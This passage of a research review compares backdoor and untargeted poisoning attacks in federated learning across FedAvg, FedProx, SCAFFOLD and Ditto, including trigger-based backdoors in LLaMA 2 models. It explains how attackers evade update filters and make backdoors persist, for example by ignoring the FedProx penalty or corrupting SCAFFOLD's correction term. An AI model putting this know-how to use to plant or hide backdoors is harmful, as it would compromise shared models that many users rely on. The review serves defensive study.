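|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 63.92% | 71.58% | 74.74% | 74.49% | 75.76% |
| Three words together | 86.00% | 84.00% | 85.00% | 88.00% | 82.00% |
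| Any one of three words | 6.32% | 29.29% | 57.58% | 56.12% | 50.00% |
| A statement of the year | 41.00% | 39.39% | 41.67% | 55.10% | 42.00% |
| A topic phrase | 82.00% | 84.85% | 79.59% | 90.91% | 81.00% |
| Average | 55.85% | 61.82% | 67.72% | 72.92% | 66.15% |

Average ASR falls at every step as skew increases from α = 100 to α = 0.1, for a total drop of 17 points. However, it is lower with IID data than at α = 10 or 100.

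The table is not strong evidence that skew weakens backdoors either. The average ASR falls by 10.3 points between IID data and α = 0.1, but by only 2 points if we exclude the attack triggered by any one of three words. Each ASR comes from about 100 test prompts, so an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone.

The skew is also unusual because the clients differ in text length, with α controlling the mix of five length categories. A client with only short texts can still learn to answer a trigger with an insult, whereas an image client with no pictures of a class can't learn that class from its own data.

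The models may have been unusable anyway. In a separate test of ordinary text quality, the FedAvg model had a perplexity of about 256,000, whereas guessing uniformly among LLaMA 2's 32,000 tokens would give 32,000.

*FedGraph* does provide direct evidence for part of the mechanism. It links two clients when the cosine between their updates exceeds 0.8. In one example, it linked all four malicious clients to one another and none of the six honest clients to any other client. The malicious clients trained on their own data and had no common model to aim for, so their shared goal was apparently enough to align their updates, unlike in the data poisoning that Lai and colleagues measured.

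In a second example, all six honest updates were also linked to one another, so honest updates do not always scatter. Where the attacker's updates did agree more than the honest ones, this did not lead to a higher ASR under stronger skew.

### Attacks that only lower accuracy

The experiments in *Towards Robust Federated Learning* (Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues, 2025) are often mentioned alongside these, but they test untargeted poisoning rather than backdoors. Malicious clients train on wrong labels to make the model worse at everything. The attack has no trigger or target class, so its success is measured by how much clean accuracy falls.

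Soubih and colleagues attacked FedAvg and FedNova, a variant that adjusts for the number of local steps each client takes. They trained an image classifier to tell apart eight types of blood cell. Of 50 clients, 30% were malicious, and five clients took part in each of 100 rounds. They divided the data using Dirichlet splits at α = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, or gave each client seven, four or two classes. FedAvg and FedNova both lost accuracy as skew increased, but FedNova lost less.

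Skew lowers accuracy even without an attack, but Soubih and colleagues report that an attack reduces accuracy by more when skew is strong, and that poisoning and skew worsen each other's effects. They present the accuracies only in plots, without repeated runs or printed values, so the size of this extra loss is hard to judge. Their discussion also includes FedProx among the algorithms harmed by attacks, but they describe attack experiments only for FedAvg and FedNova.

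They also found that the number of malicious clients mattered more than the share of poisoned data on each. This may be partly because few clients take part in each round. When five clients are drawn from a pool of 50 that includes 15 malicious ones, about 15% of rounds have a malicious majority. In those rounds the average mostly reflects wrong labels, and differences among the honest clients' updates would worsen the effect.

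*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports a similar pattern when clients protect privacy by adding random noise to what they send. Stronger skew generally made the model more vulnerable to model poisoning, but not always when the server used the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. The paper attributes this exception to malicious clients with very unbalanced data sending uneven updates, which the server is more likely to discard.

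## How differing data affect defences that filter updates

A server cannot inspect the clients' data, so most defences compare updates with one another to find poisoned ones. They assume that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble each other, so a poisoned update should be an outlier. Label skew can make honest updates differ so much that poisoned ones no longer stand out, as Zawad and colleagues' similarity measurements also showed. It can also make an honest client with rare data look like an outlier. If the server rejects that client's update, the shared model loses examples that few other clients hold, and clean accuracy falls.

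*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such defences, and even the strongest left ASR above 90% at α = 0.1. Some newer defences have much lower reported ASRs, but only from tests run by their own developers.

### Krum and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) examines Krum, a rule that keeps only the most typical update. If the server receives n updates and expects at most q malicious ones, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − q − 2 closest updates, then keeps the one with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. The trimmed mean instead drops the extreme values of each weight separately.

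Both rules can reject an honest client and keep a malicious one. Suppose seven clients each send a change to a single weight. Five honest clients with common data send values from 0.8 to 1.2. A sixth honest client, the only one with pictures of trucks, sends 3.0, and a malicious client sends 1.4. With q = 1, each Krum score is computed from the four nearest updates.

| Update | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 (malicious) | 3.0 (trucks) |
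|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 13.41 |

The average of the six honest updates is 1.33, and plain averaging of all seven gives 1.34. Krum selects 1.0. Multi-Krum, which keeps six updates here, rejects only the truck client's update and gives 1.07. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, 0.8 and 3.0, and gives 1.12. All three defences move the model further from the honest average than the attacker does. But a real update has millions of weights, and small malicious changes to many of them can add up to a backdoor.

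### Accuracy lost without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues measured how much rejecting unusual clients harms training when no clients are malicious. They trained a network with 20 clients on handwritten digits, in which each successive digit was rarer than the last. They also tested a remedy called bucketing, in which the server averages random pairs of updates before applying the filtering rule.

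| Rule | IID data | Data divided by digit | Data divided by digit, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Median of each weight | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model with an accuracy below 90% had learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been similarly unbalanced, since a model that recognised only three of ten equally common digits would score about 30%.

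The rules caused these losses by discarding updates from clients that held the rare digits. Client drift cannot explain the losses, because clients reported after every training step and plain averaging lost almost no accuracy. Bucketing helps because the average of two clients' updates is less unusual than a single client's update. However, one malicious client then contaminates the whole pair, so the share of malicious inputs can double.

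Another rule, centred clipping, limits how far each update can pull the average but rejects none. It reached 98.78% on both IID and divided data.

### An error that no rule can avoid

A better rule cannot remove the problem entirely, because a malicious client can send exactly what an honest client with unusual data would send. Suppose nine clients have the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and a tenth behaves as if its loss were ½(w − 10)². The best model for all honest clients is w = 1 if the tenth client is honest and w = 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any w it chooses is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Moving the tenth client's apparent optimum to 20, or replacing one of the nine with a second client like the tenth, doubles this minimum error.

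Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. Let δ be the malicious fraction of clients, and let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. For any training algorithm, there are client losses for which the expected squared gradient of the honest clients' overall loss, at the model it returns, is at least of the order of

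δζ².

The gradient would be zero at the optimum, so this error remains however long training lasts. It grows with the fraction of malicious clients and the differences between honest clients. In the ten-client example, δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 9 when all clients are honest, so the minimum squared error is δζ²/[4(1 − δ)] = 0.25.

The bound describes the worst case. If a model is large enough to fit every client's data, all honest gradients shrink to zero at the optimum. Honest updates then become more alike during training, which makes a malicious update easier to notice. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum under this condition, provided the malicious fraction is small relative to how much the honest gradients differ. They expect most realistic networks to be large enough.

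This theory concerns general corruption of the model and does not predict ASR. A backdoor may hardly change the loss on ordinary data, so a model could be close to the optimum and still contain one. But the reason for the bound applies to backdoors too, since the server cannot tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one that imitates it.

### Nine defences under label skew

Ye and colleagues break each defence into three parts:

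1. a measurement of each client, such as its full update or only the last layer of its model
2. a comparison that makes differences clearer, such as the distance to every other client or to a trusted update
3. a decision rule, such as a fixed cut-off or a clustering algorithm that sorts clients into groups

The experiments used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and 25 clients took part in each round. Malicious clients poisoned 20% of their data with a distributed backdoor, the same general kind of attack that Zawad and colleagues used. The tests covered five image datasets and one set of loan records, with IID data and with label, feature and quantity skew. A defence counted as successful if it brought ASR below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 points.

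The table gives ASR with each defence in place, from a discussion that centres on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What the server compares | ASR under label skew |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | distances between full updates | 91.87% at α = 0.1 |
| FreqFed | the same distances, after a frequency transform | 93.45% at α = 0.1 |
| FLDetector | each update with a prediction from earlier rounds | 96.3% at α = 0.1 |
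| FLShield | changes in each model's loss, class by class | above 93% at α = 0.1 or with two classes per client |
| FoolsGold | similarity between last layers | above 92% |
| FL-Defender | distances between last layers | above 95% |
| CrowdGuard | internal activations on other clients' data | above 90% |
| FLTrust | each update with one trained on the server's clean data | above 92% |
| Multi-Metrics | total distances by several measures | generally above 90% |

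The first four defences succeeded under most other conditions. FLAME and FreqFed keep each client's distance to every other client as a separate number, then use a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups itself. Ye and colleagues found this more reliable than adding the distances together or using a fixed cut-off.

Measurements of the last layer worked poorly under label skew because that layer depends strongly on a client's class mix. Malicious clients with different classes stopped resembling each other, as did honest ones. Defences that test models on data failed under label skew because an honest model trained mostly on cats tends to label everything as a cat, which makes it look much like a backdoored model that favours its target class.

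Skew in the inputs did far less harm. Adding different amounts of noise to each client's images gave almost the same results as IID data, and most defences worked on FEMNIST. Quantity skew weakened FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard.

When Ye and colleagues varied α in smaller steps on CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working below about 0.4. This limit also depends on the network and dataset. Defences failed more often with larger networks, and almost all failed on CINIC-10, which is larger and more varied than CIFAR-10 but has the same number of classes. FLShield failed there even with IID data. Several defences also did better when malicious clients poisoned more of their data, so a defence that stops a heavy attack may still fail against a lighter one.

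In the most extreme test, each honest client had a single class and the attacker mislabelled unusual images, so honest and malicious clients both gave one label to all their images. FLDetector and FLShield rated malicious clients above honest ones, because the shared model had learned more from the consistent malicious updates than from the conflicting honest ones. Only FoolsGold succeeded. It looks for clients that resemble each other too closely, and the malicious clients all drew their images from the same source.

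### Which honest clients get rejected

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports how often defences rejected updates on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round. At α = 0.9, with one malicious client in each round, Multi-Krum rejected 50.8% of honest updates and accepted 57.0% of malicious ones, so a malicious update was more likely to be accepted than an honest one. These rates imply that Multi-Krum kept exactly five updates per round, so its settings, rather than skew, determined how many it rejected. Clean accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 94.5% under FedMAST, the paper's own defence, which combines several measurements with each client's history.

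FedMAST also rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates at α from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rejections were spread unevenly across clients. In one test at α = 0.3, it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19%. Those five had typical class mixes, with their largest class making up 43% of their data, compared with 46% across all clients. Class proportions alone therefore do not predict which clients a filter will exclude.

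Clean accuracy in that test fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end, presumably because other clients held enough similar images to make up for the five. In the digits test of Karimireddy and colleagues, by contrast, the rejected clients held most examples of the rare digits.

Filtering can even increase an attacker's influence. In *FedGraph*'s language-model tests at α = 0.9, FLAME and FreqFed each rejected about half of the honest updates but only 19% and 23% of the malicious ones, averaged over five attacks. At these rates, filtering raises the malicious clients' share of the updates from 40% to just over half.

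### Defences that look for too much agreement

If honest updates differ widely while malicious ones are similar, a server can treat close similarity as a sign of an attack. *FedGraph* does this by examining the pattern of links it makes between clients. The table gives its results by skew, again averaged over five attacks.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 100 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
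| Malicious updates detected | 85.25% | 93.55% | 98.25% | 98.25% | 91.75% |
| Honest updates rejected | 5.00% | 2.83% | 1.00% | 0.67% | 3.00% |
| ASR with the defence | 0.20% | 1.29% | 0.00% | 0.40% | 2.42% |

Detection is best under mild skew. With IID data, honest updates may agree so closely that malicious ones stand out less. The drop at α = 0.1 comes largely from one attack, triggered by a statement of the year, whose detection rate fell to 56.25%. Because the clients differed in text length and not in classes, these results are weak evidence about the effects of label skew.

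Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, apply a similar idea to images. Their defence, FeRA, runs 64 images through each returned model and compares the internal features. They observed that features varied less in backdoored models than in honest ones. FeRA flags clients that combine low variation with close similarity to another client and weak alignment with the shared model. A second check flags clients whose features vary far more than usual, which can reveal enlarged updates. FeRA reduces flagged updates to a tenth of their normal weight, so an honest client with rare data keeps some influence.

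The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight attacks.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 7.63% | 1.92% | 1.70% | 2.75% | 1.47% |
| Highest ASR of any attack | 18.69% | 6.25% | 5.13% | 5.90% | 2.94% |
| Clean accuracy | 79.80% | 84.95% | 90.83% | 90.41% | 91.81% |

Three attacks cause most of the increase at α = 0.1. Four others have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 2%, which is roughly the rate for an unattacked model with 80% accuracy. Obioma and colleagues label the last column IID, although data at α = 1.0 are still skewed.

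FeRA's own developers reported these results, and they tested it against a weaker attacker than Ye and colleagues used. Ten per cent of clients were malicious, so a round of ten included about one on average, and on CIFAR-10 the attack began only after 2,000 rounds of clean training. FLAME also did well in this setting, holding ASR to 14.73% against the Neurotoxin attack at α = 0.2, although Ye and colleagues found it ineffective at that level of skew. FeRA's ASR at α = 0.1 might therefore not stay low against an attacker who controls 30% of the clients.

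FeRA may also lower clean accuracy more as the data become more skewed. Under Neurotoxin, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at α = 0.5 and by 4.2 points at α = 0.2. But the undefended accuracy at α = 0.5 is 87.85% in one of the paper's comparisons and 90.16% in another, so small differences are unreliable.

### Filtering followed by fine-tuning

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that filters stop malicious updates that differ greatly from honest ones, while further training on clean data can erase backdoors from updates that differ only slightly. Their defence combines the two, using 2,000 clean images on the server.

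The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knew the defence and saw every honest update before sending its own.

| Filter, followed by fine-tuning | ASR, IID | ASR, α = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, IID | Clean accuracy, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66% | 12.63% | 74.86% | 70.14% |
| Krum | 26.87% | 19.94% | 76.03% | 73.32% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.51% | 37.89% | 79.56% | 74.31% |

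Fenaux and colleagues describe all three combinations as undefeated, but they count a defence as successful if ASR is below 50%. Under the 20% limit used by Ye and colleagues, Multi-Metrics would fail in both settings and Krum would narrowly pass at α = 0.5. Clean accuracy is also well below the roughly 85% that an undefended model reaches on IID data.

Without fine-tuning, skew made Multi-Metrics easier to defeat but FLAME harder. The attacker needed two malicious clients to defeat Multi-Metrics at α = 0.5, compared with four on IID data. Defeating FLAME took four malicious clients at α = 0.5, compared with two on IID data. Krum failed against a single malicious client in both settings.

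We expect skew to interfere less with fine-tuning than with a filter, because fine-tuning does not depend on honest updates resembling each other. But it requires clean data that represent all clients, like the shared images that Zhao and colleagues used to restore accuracy. These developers' tests of skew also stop at α = 0.5, where FLAME without fine-tuning still worked against the simpler attack that Ye and colleagues used.

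## FedAvg and FedProx compared under backdoor poisoning

The FedProx penalty limits how far one round of local training can change the shared model, so it might limit a backdoor. But it might also limit the honest clients' updates that would otherwise remove the backdoor.

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) each compare FedAvg and FedProx under the same attacks. When the server simply averaged the updates, ASR was nearly the same with both algorithms. But neither paper states μ, so FedProx's penalty may have been too weak to make a difference.

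### Whether malicious clients apply the penalty

In FedProx, every client is supposed to add the penalty to its training loss, but the server cannot verify that it does. The penalty's expected effect on a backdoor attack therefore depends on how much control the attacker has over a compromised client's training.

In data poisoning, malicious clients run the standard training code, so FedProx's proximal penalty shortens their updates as well as those of honest clients. The attacker's share of the average stays roughly the same, so ASR should change little.

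An attacker who controls the training code can drop FedProx's proximal penalty, which then applies only to the honest clients. The penalty keeps their models close to the shared model, including any backdoor already in it. The attack success rate (ASR) should then be higher than under FedAvg, and the backdoor should last longer.

In *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues argue that defences that add a term to each client's training loss rely on clients to apply it, which a malicious client can refuse to do. They also argue that methods for correcting client drift, including FedProx, assume trustworthy clients and so provide no defence against backdoors.

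The objection also applies to their own defence, which compares how important each weight is to each client. The clients calculate this importance on their private data, so the server has to trust what a malicious client reports.

### Nine honest clients and one attacker

A model with a single weight, w, shows how much it can matter whether a client follows the training procedure. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Nine honest clients each have the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. A tenth client belongs to an attacker and returns w = 10 in every round. All ten clients count equally in the average, and the honest clients train until they minimize their loss plus any penalty.

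Under FedAvg, the honest clients return 0, so the average is 10/10 = 1 in every round. Under FedProx, each honest client returns μw_t/(1 + μ), as client 1 did in the earlier example. The next shared model is

w_{t+1} = 0.9 · μw_t/(1 + μ) + 1,

and repeated rounds settle at

w = (1 + μ)/(1 + 0.1μ).

The FedProx model moves to 1.82 at μ = 1 and 5.26 at μ = 9. An attacker would have to return 52.6 instead of 10 to move a FedAvg model to 5.26, so the penalty lets an ordinary-looking malicious model have the effect of a much larger one.

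The result changes if the attacker includes the FedProx penalty in its training. Let the attacker's loss be ½s(w − 10)², where s is its steepness relative to an honest client's loss.

| Attacker | Final w, FedAvg | Final w, μ = 1 | Final w, μ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the penalty and returns 10 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| Obeys, with a loss as steep as the honest one (s = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
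| Obeys, with a loss nine times as steep (s = 9) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| Obeys, with a loss a ninth as steep (s = 1/9) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

If all ten clients' losses are equally steep, the penalty shortens every update by the same factor, so the balance between the attacker and the honest clients does not change. If the steepness differs, FedProx moves the global model towards the optimum of the ten losses combined, as it did for the two honest clients in the earlier example. The attacker's loss is one of the ten, and steeper losses have more influence on that optimum. Even an attacker that applies the penalty could therefore gain or lose from FedProx, depending on how steep the loss on its poisoned data is.

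The penalty also slows recovery. If an honest client replaces the attacker that ignored the penalty, each round then multiplies w by μ/(1 + μ).

| μ | w when the attacker leaves | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 0.64 |

Slow recovery matters most when the server picks the attacker's client only occasionally. If the attacker takes part in one round in ten, w averages 0.1 over all rounds under FedAvg and 0.95 under FedProx with μ = 9.

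These values of μ are large for the example. The weak penalties that worked best in NIID-Bench's CIFAR-10 tests would shorten an update to between 69% and 96% of its FedAvg length. w would settle at 1.04 if honest clients covered 96% of the distance to their optimum each round, and at 1.39 if they covered 69%.

The example also leaves out a possible benefit of FedProx's penalty, because its honest clients all have the same optimum and so do not drift. When honest clients' data differ, their updates partly cancel. By reducing drift, the penalty might make those updates agree more and so better counteract the attacker's. The net effect on a real network therefore has to be measured in experiments.

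### Lyu and colleagues' comparison

Lyu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in a study of personalised federated learning. They trained a shared model with each algorithm, and every client then fine-tuned it on its own data before testing. Ten clients took part in each round. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a quarter of their data.

The experiments used three image datasets and N-BaIoT, a collection of network traffic from nine internet-connected devices. The Dirichlet α was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and N-BaIoT, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training lasted 100 to 300 rounds, depending on the dataset.

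They tested six attacks:

- Sybil: malicious clients train on poisoned data and send back the result.
- Model replacement: they also enlarge their updates twentyfold.
- PGD: they keep the poisoned model within a set distance of the shared one.
- Neurotoxin: they target weights that honest clients rarely change.
- CerP: they adjust the trigger slightly and limit how far the poisoned model deviates.
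- PFedBA, the paper's own attack: they optimise the trigger so that learning the backdoor resembles learning the ordinary task.

The table gives ASR without a server defence, for FedAvg and then FedProx, in per cent.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | N-BaIoT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 / 10.4 | 5.2 / 4.4 | 6.6 / 7.5 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Sybil | 49.6 / 49.3 | 92.7 / 94.2 | 43.7 / 47.5 | 82.0 / 81.0 |
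| Model replacement | 10.6 / 10.7 | 31.5 / 32.7 | 44.4 / 46.3 | 34.7 / 32.8 |
| PGD | 25.9 / 25.9 | 86.1 / 85.9 | 44.5 / 45.4 | 78.3 / 77.3 |
| Neurotoxin | 48.2 / 47.6 | 93.0 / 92.8 | 47.3 / 56.6 | 79.2 / 79.7 |
| CerP | 62.9 / 63.4 | 95.4 / 94.3 | 64.3 / 62.3 | 81.7 / 81.0 |
| PFedBA | 97.4 / 97.3 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 98.1 | 100 / 100 |

Across the 24 attacked pairs, FedProx's ASR is higher than FedAvg's in nine, lower in twelve and equal in three. It is 0.4 points higher on average, but the average difference falls to 0.03 points without the Neurotoxin pair on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90.3% for FedAvg and 90.4% for FedProx, and the two are identical on the other three datasets.

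The standard deviations in these results range from 0.6 to 5 points, and only the 9.3-point Neurotoxin gap is larger than 5 points. Even that gap may be due to chance. FedBN, a variant of FedAvg that keeps some layers local, has exactly the same results as FedAvg for most of the CIFAR-10 attacks, but its ASR under Neurotoxin is 5.4 points higher, at 52.7%. If the two algorithms behaved alike in this experiment, repeated Neurotoxin runs can differ by several points by chance.

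Without the value of μ, we can't tell whether FedAvg and FedProx agree closely only because the proximal penalty was very weak. A CIFAR-10 client holds 500 images on average, or about eight batches, and the learning rate was 0.1. Assuming a constant gradient, one epoch of local training at μ = 0.01 would give an update more than 99% as long as under FedAvg, compared with 71% at μ = 1. On Fashion-MNIST, all six ASRs agree to within 0.6 points, as expected with a very weak penalty.

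The comparison also cannot distinguish attackers who apply the FedProx penalty from those who drop it. The threat model lets attackers change the training procedure, but Lyu and colleagues do not say whether malicious clients kept the penalty in the Sybil attack. PFedBA uses its own training objective, without the penalty, but its ASR is near 100% under both algorithms, which leaves no room for FedProx to raise it.

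Local fine-tuning may also hide a difference between FedAvg and FedProx. Fine-tuning on clean data weakens the backdoor in each client's copy of the model, and the reported ASRs were measured only on these copies. The backdoor could be stronger in FedProx's shared model than in FedAvg's and still end up equally weak after fine-tuning.

### FedMID's comparison

FedMID is a defence that feeds random noise through each returned model and compares the models' internal outputs. Han, Song and colleagues tested it mainly with FedAvg and repeated the basic experiments with FedProx. Four of the 20 clients were malicious and stamped a small pattern on 50% or 80% of their images. Ten clients trained for one epoch in each of 100 rounds, with α = 0.5.

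The comparison below uses the rows for plain averaging, which the paper labels "FedAvg" even in its FedProx tables. The spreads are standard deviations over the last ten rounds. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, FedAvg | 50.9% ± 25.1 | 48.1% ± 48.1 | 22.0% ± 2.2 | 96.1% ± 1.3 |
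| ASR, FedProx | 51.5% ± 20.7 | 45.1% ± 39.9 | 21.6% ± 1.7 | 96.7% ± 0.5 |
| Clean accuracy, FedAvg | 69.3% ± 3.7 | 31.1% ± 11.6 | 92.5% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 1.1 |
| Clean accuracy, FedProx | 70.7% ± 2.7 | 37.8% ± 5.2 | 91.5% ± 0.8 | 39.1% ± 0.4 |

ASR differs by at most 3 points between FedAvg and FedProx, but a larger difference could have shown up on only two of the datasets. On SVHN, ASR also stays near 21% under almost every defence, so this is probably the rate for a model without a working backdoor. On TinyImageNet, ASR is close to its maximum. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it swings so widely from round to round that a difference of 10 points could go unnoticed.

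Han, Song and colleagues varied α from 0.25 to 5 on CIFAR-10, and the results considered here are for FedAvg only. As α increased, reducing the skew, clean accuracy rose from 63% to 82%, while ASR stayed between 51% and 62% with no clear trend. In this set-up, skew therefore lowered clean accuracy without much changing ASR, which leaves little skew-related change in ASR for FedProx to reverse.

They also varied the number of local training epochs. Training for fewer epochs limits how far a client's model moves from the global model, much as the FedProx penalty does. ASR was 50.9% with one local epoch, 38.6% with two, 42.1% with five and 42.9% with ten. The standard deviations were 17 to 25 points, so there is no reliable trend. Malicious clients trained for the same number of epochs as honest ones, and the absence of a large effect is to be expected when attackers follow the standard training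 procedure. These results provide little evidence about attackers who train for longer than honest clients.

### Larger differences when the server filters updates

FedAvg and FedProx sometimes differ much more when the server runs a defence. Lyu and colleagues tested four defences: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FLAME and DnC. DnC removes the updates that deviate most along the updates' main direction of variation. The table gives FedProx's ASR minus FedAvg's, in percentage points. The averages cover six attacks without a defence and 24 combinations of attack and defence.

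| Dataset | Average, no defence | Largest, no defence | Average, with a defence | Largest, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| N-BaIoT | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | +2.2 | +9.3 | −2.9 | −18.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −52.3 |

The largest gap was for the Sybil attack on CIFAR-100 with Multi-Krum, where ASR was 62.0% under FedAvg and 9.7% under FedProx. FedProx's penalty could plausibly help Multi-Krum because it shortens honest updates, which makes a malicious client that ignores the penalty stand out more. But with the same filter and dataset, the CerP attack had a higher ASR under FedProx (28.6%) than under FedAvg (13.5%). With FLAME, CerP's ASR was 72.7% under FedProx and 53.1% under FedAvg.

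In FedMID's experiments, too, changing from FedAvg to FedProx raised ASR with some defences and lowered it with others. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 70.6% to 47.8% when the server took the median of each weight, but rose from 19.0% to 54.0% with the trimmed mean. The 19.0% looks like an outlier, because the trimmed mean had an ASR of 52.9% with more skewed data and 56.7% with less skewed data. The FedMID defence had nearly the same ASR with both algorithms, at 11.8% and 12.0%. On TinyImageNet, changing to FedProx raised ASR with DnC from 32.6% to 86.5%.

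These swings may occur because a filter either accepts or rejects each update. A slight change in training can determine whether a borderline malicious update is accepted, and an accepted one strengthens the backdoor for later rounds. Individual gaps can therefore be much larger than the usual spread even if FedProx neither helps nor harms the defence. Over all 96 combinations in Lyu and colleagues' results, FedProx's ASR is on average 0.7 points lower than FedAvg's, or 0.1 points lower if the 52-point gap is excluded.

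### A penalty that binds only honest clients

Lyu and colleagues' results for another algorithm, Ditto, are closer to the case in which only honest clients apply FedProx's proximal penalty. In Ditto, each client trains a personal model that is left out of the average, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model. If the shared model contains a backdoor, this penalty keeps an honest client's personal model close to the backdoored one. Fine-tuning after FedAvg has no such penalty.

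The next table averages ASR over the five attacks other than PFedBA, without a server defence. It also includes the drift-correcting method SCAFFOLD.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | Ditto | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.4% | 39.4% | 37.2% | 41.1% |
| N-BaIoT | 79.7% | 80.0% | 83.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 51.6% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 70.4% | 80.5% | 44.8% |

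Ditto's average ASR is 15 points above FedAvg's on CIFAR-10 and 9 points above it on CIFAR-100, as the one-weight example predicts when a penalty keeps honest clients near a backdoored model. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Ditto's average is slightly lower than FedAvg's. Its ASR there is much higher for PGD (51.6% compared with 25.9%) but lower for Sybil, Neurotoxin and CerP.

The penalty may not be the only cause of these differences, because Ditto's personal models also follow a different training schedule from models fine-tuned after FedAvg. Fine-tuning the same shared model with and without the penalty would test its effect directly.

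PGD is roughly the opposite case, in which the attacker stays close to the shared model and honest clients train freely. Under FedAvg, this limit cut ASR on Fashion-MNIST from 49.6% with the Sybil attack to 25.9%, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (43.7% and 44.5%). Limiting the attacker's movement can therefore weaken a backdoor, but only on some tasks, and an attacker would accept the limit mainly to avoid detection.

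### SCAFFOLD's shared correction

FedProx and SCAFFOLD both address client drift, but SCAFFOLD requires clients to exchange more than their models. A SCAFFOLD client replaces the ordinary training step with

w ← w − η(g − c_k + c),

where g is the gradient on its own data, c_k is an estimate of that client's usual gradient and c is the average of these estimates over all clients. On a phone that holds only cat pictures, subtracting c_k removes the usual push towards answering "cat", and adding c replaces it with the average push from everyone's data. After training, the client reports the change in c_k along with its model, and the server uses the reports to update c.

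Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* that this gives an attacker another way to influence training. Malicious reports affect c, which every honest client then uses in every local step. In the one-weight example, suppose c_k and c would normally cancel, but false reports have shifted c by −5. An honest client with the loss ½w² then trains until w − 5 = 0 and returns 5 instead of 0. The server changes c only by the differences that clients report, so a false contribution can remain after the attacker has left.

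FedProx has no such correction term. An attacker can influence its penalty through the shared model, but the penalty only slows an honest client's movement towards its own optimum. It cannot give the client a new optimum on the far side of the shared model, as a false correction can.

The paper's attack, BadSFL, uses c to estimate how the shared model will change and trains a backdoor that should still work after those changes. It also generates artificial images to stand in for classes that the malicious client lacks. Zawad and colleagues found that representative data make a backdoor more successful, which suggests that these images would also help the attack under FedAvg.

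In the tests, 10 of the 20 clients took part in each of 100 rounds, and each client's data came from a few label-sorted blocks. The attacker joined at round 10 and left after round 40. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BadSFL still succeeded on more than 90% of the attacked inputs at round 100, while the success rates of the earlier attacks had fallen below 50% soon after round 60.

Han, Zhang and colleagues conclude that SCAFFOLD is more vulnerable than FedAvg, but all of their runs use SCAFFOLD, so they compare attacks rather than the two algorithms. They also don't run BadSFL without its use of c, so it is unclear how much of its persistence comes from the correction.

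Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that SCAFFOLD is no more vulnerable than FedAvg to attacks designed for other algorithms, at least when no defence is used. On CIFAR-100, its average ASR is 26 points below FedAvg's. One reason, according to Han, Zhang and colleagues, is that a malicious client that applies SCAFFOLD's correction as intended also corrects its poisoned model, which can weaken the backdoor.

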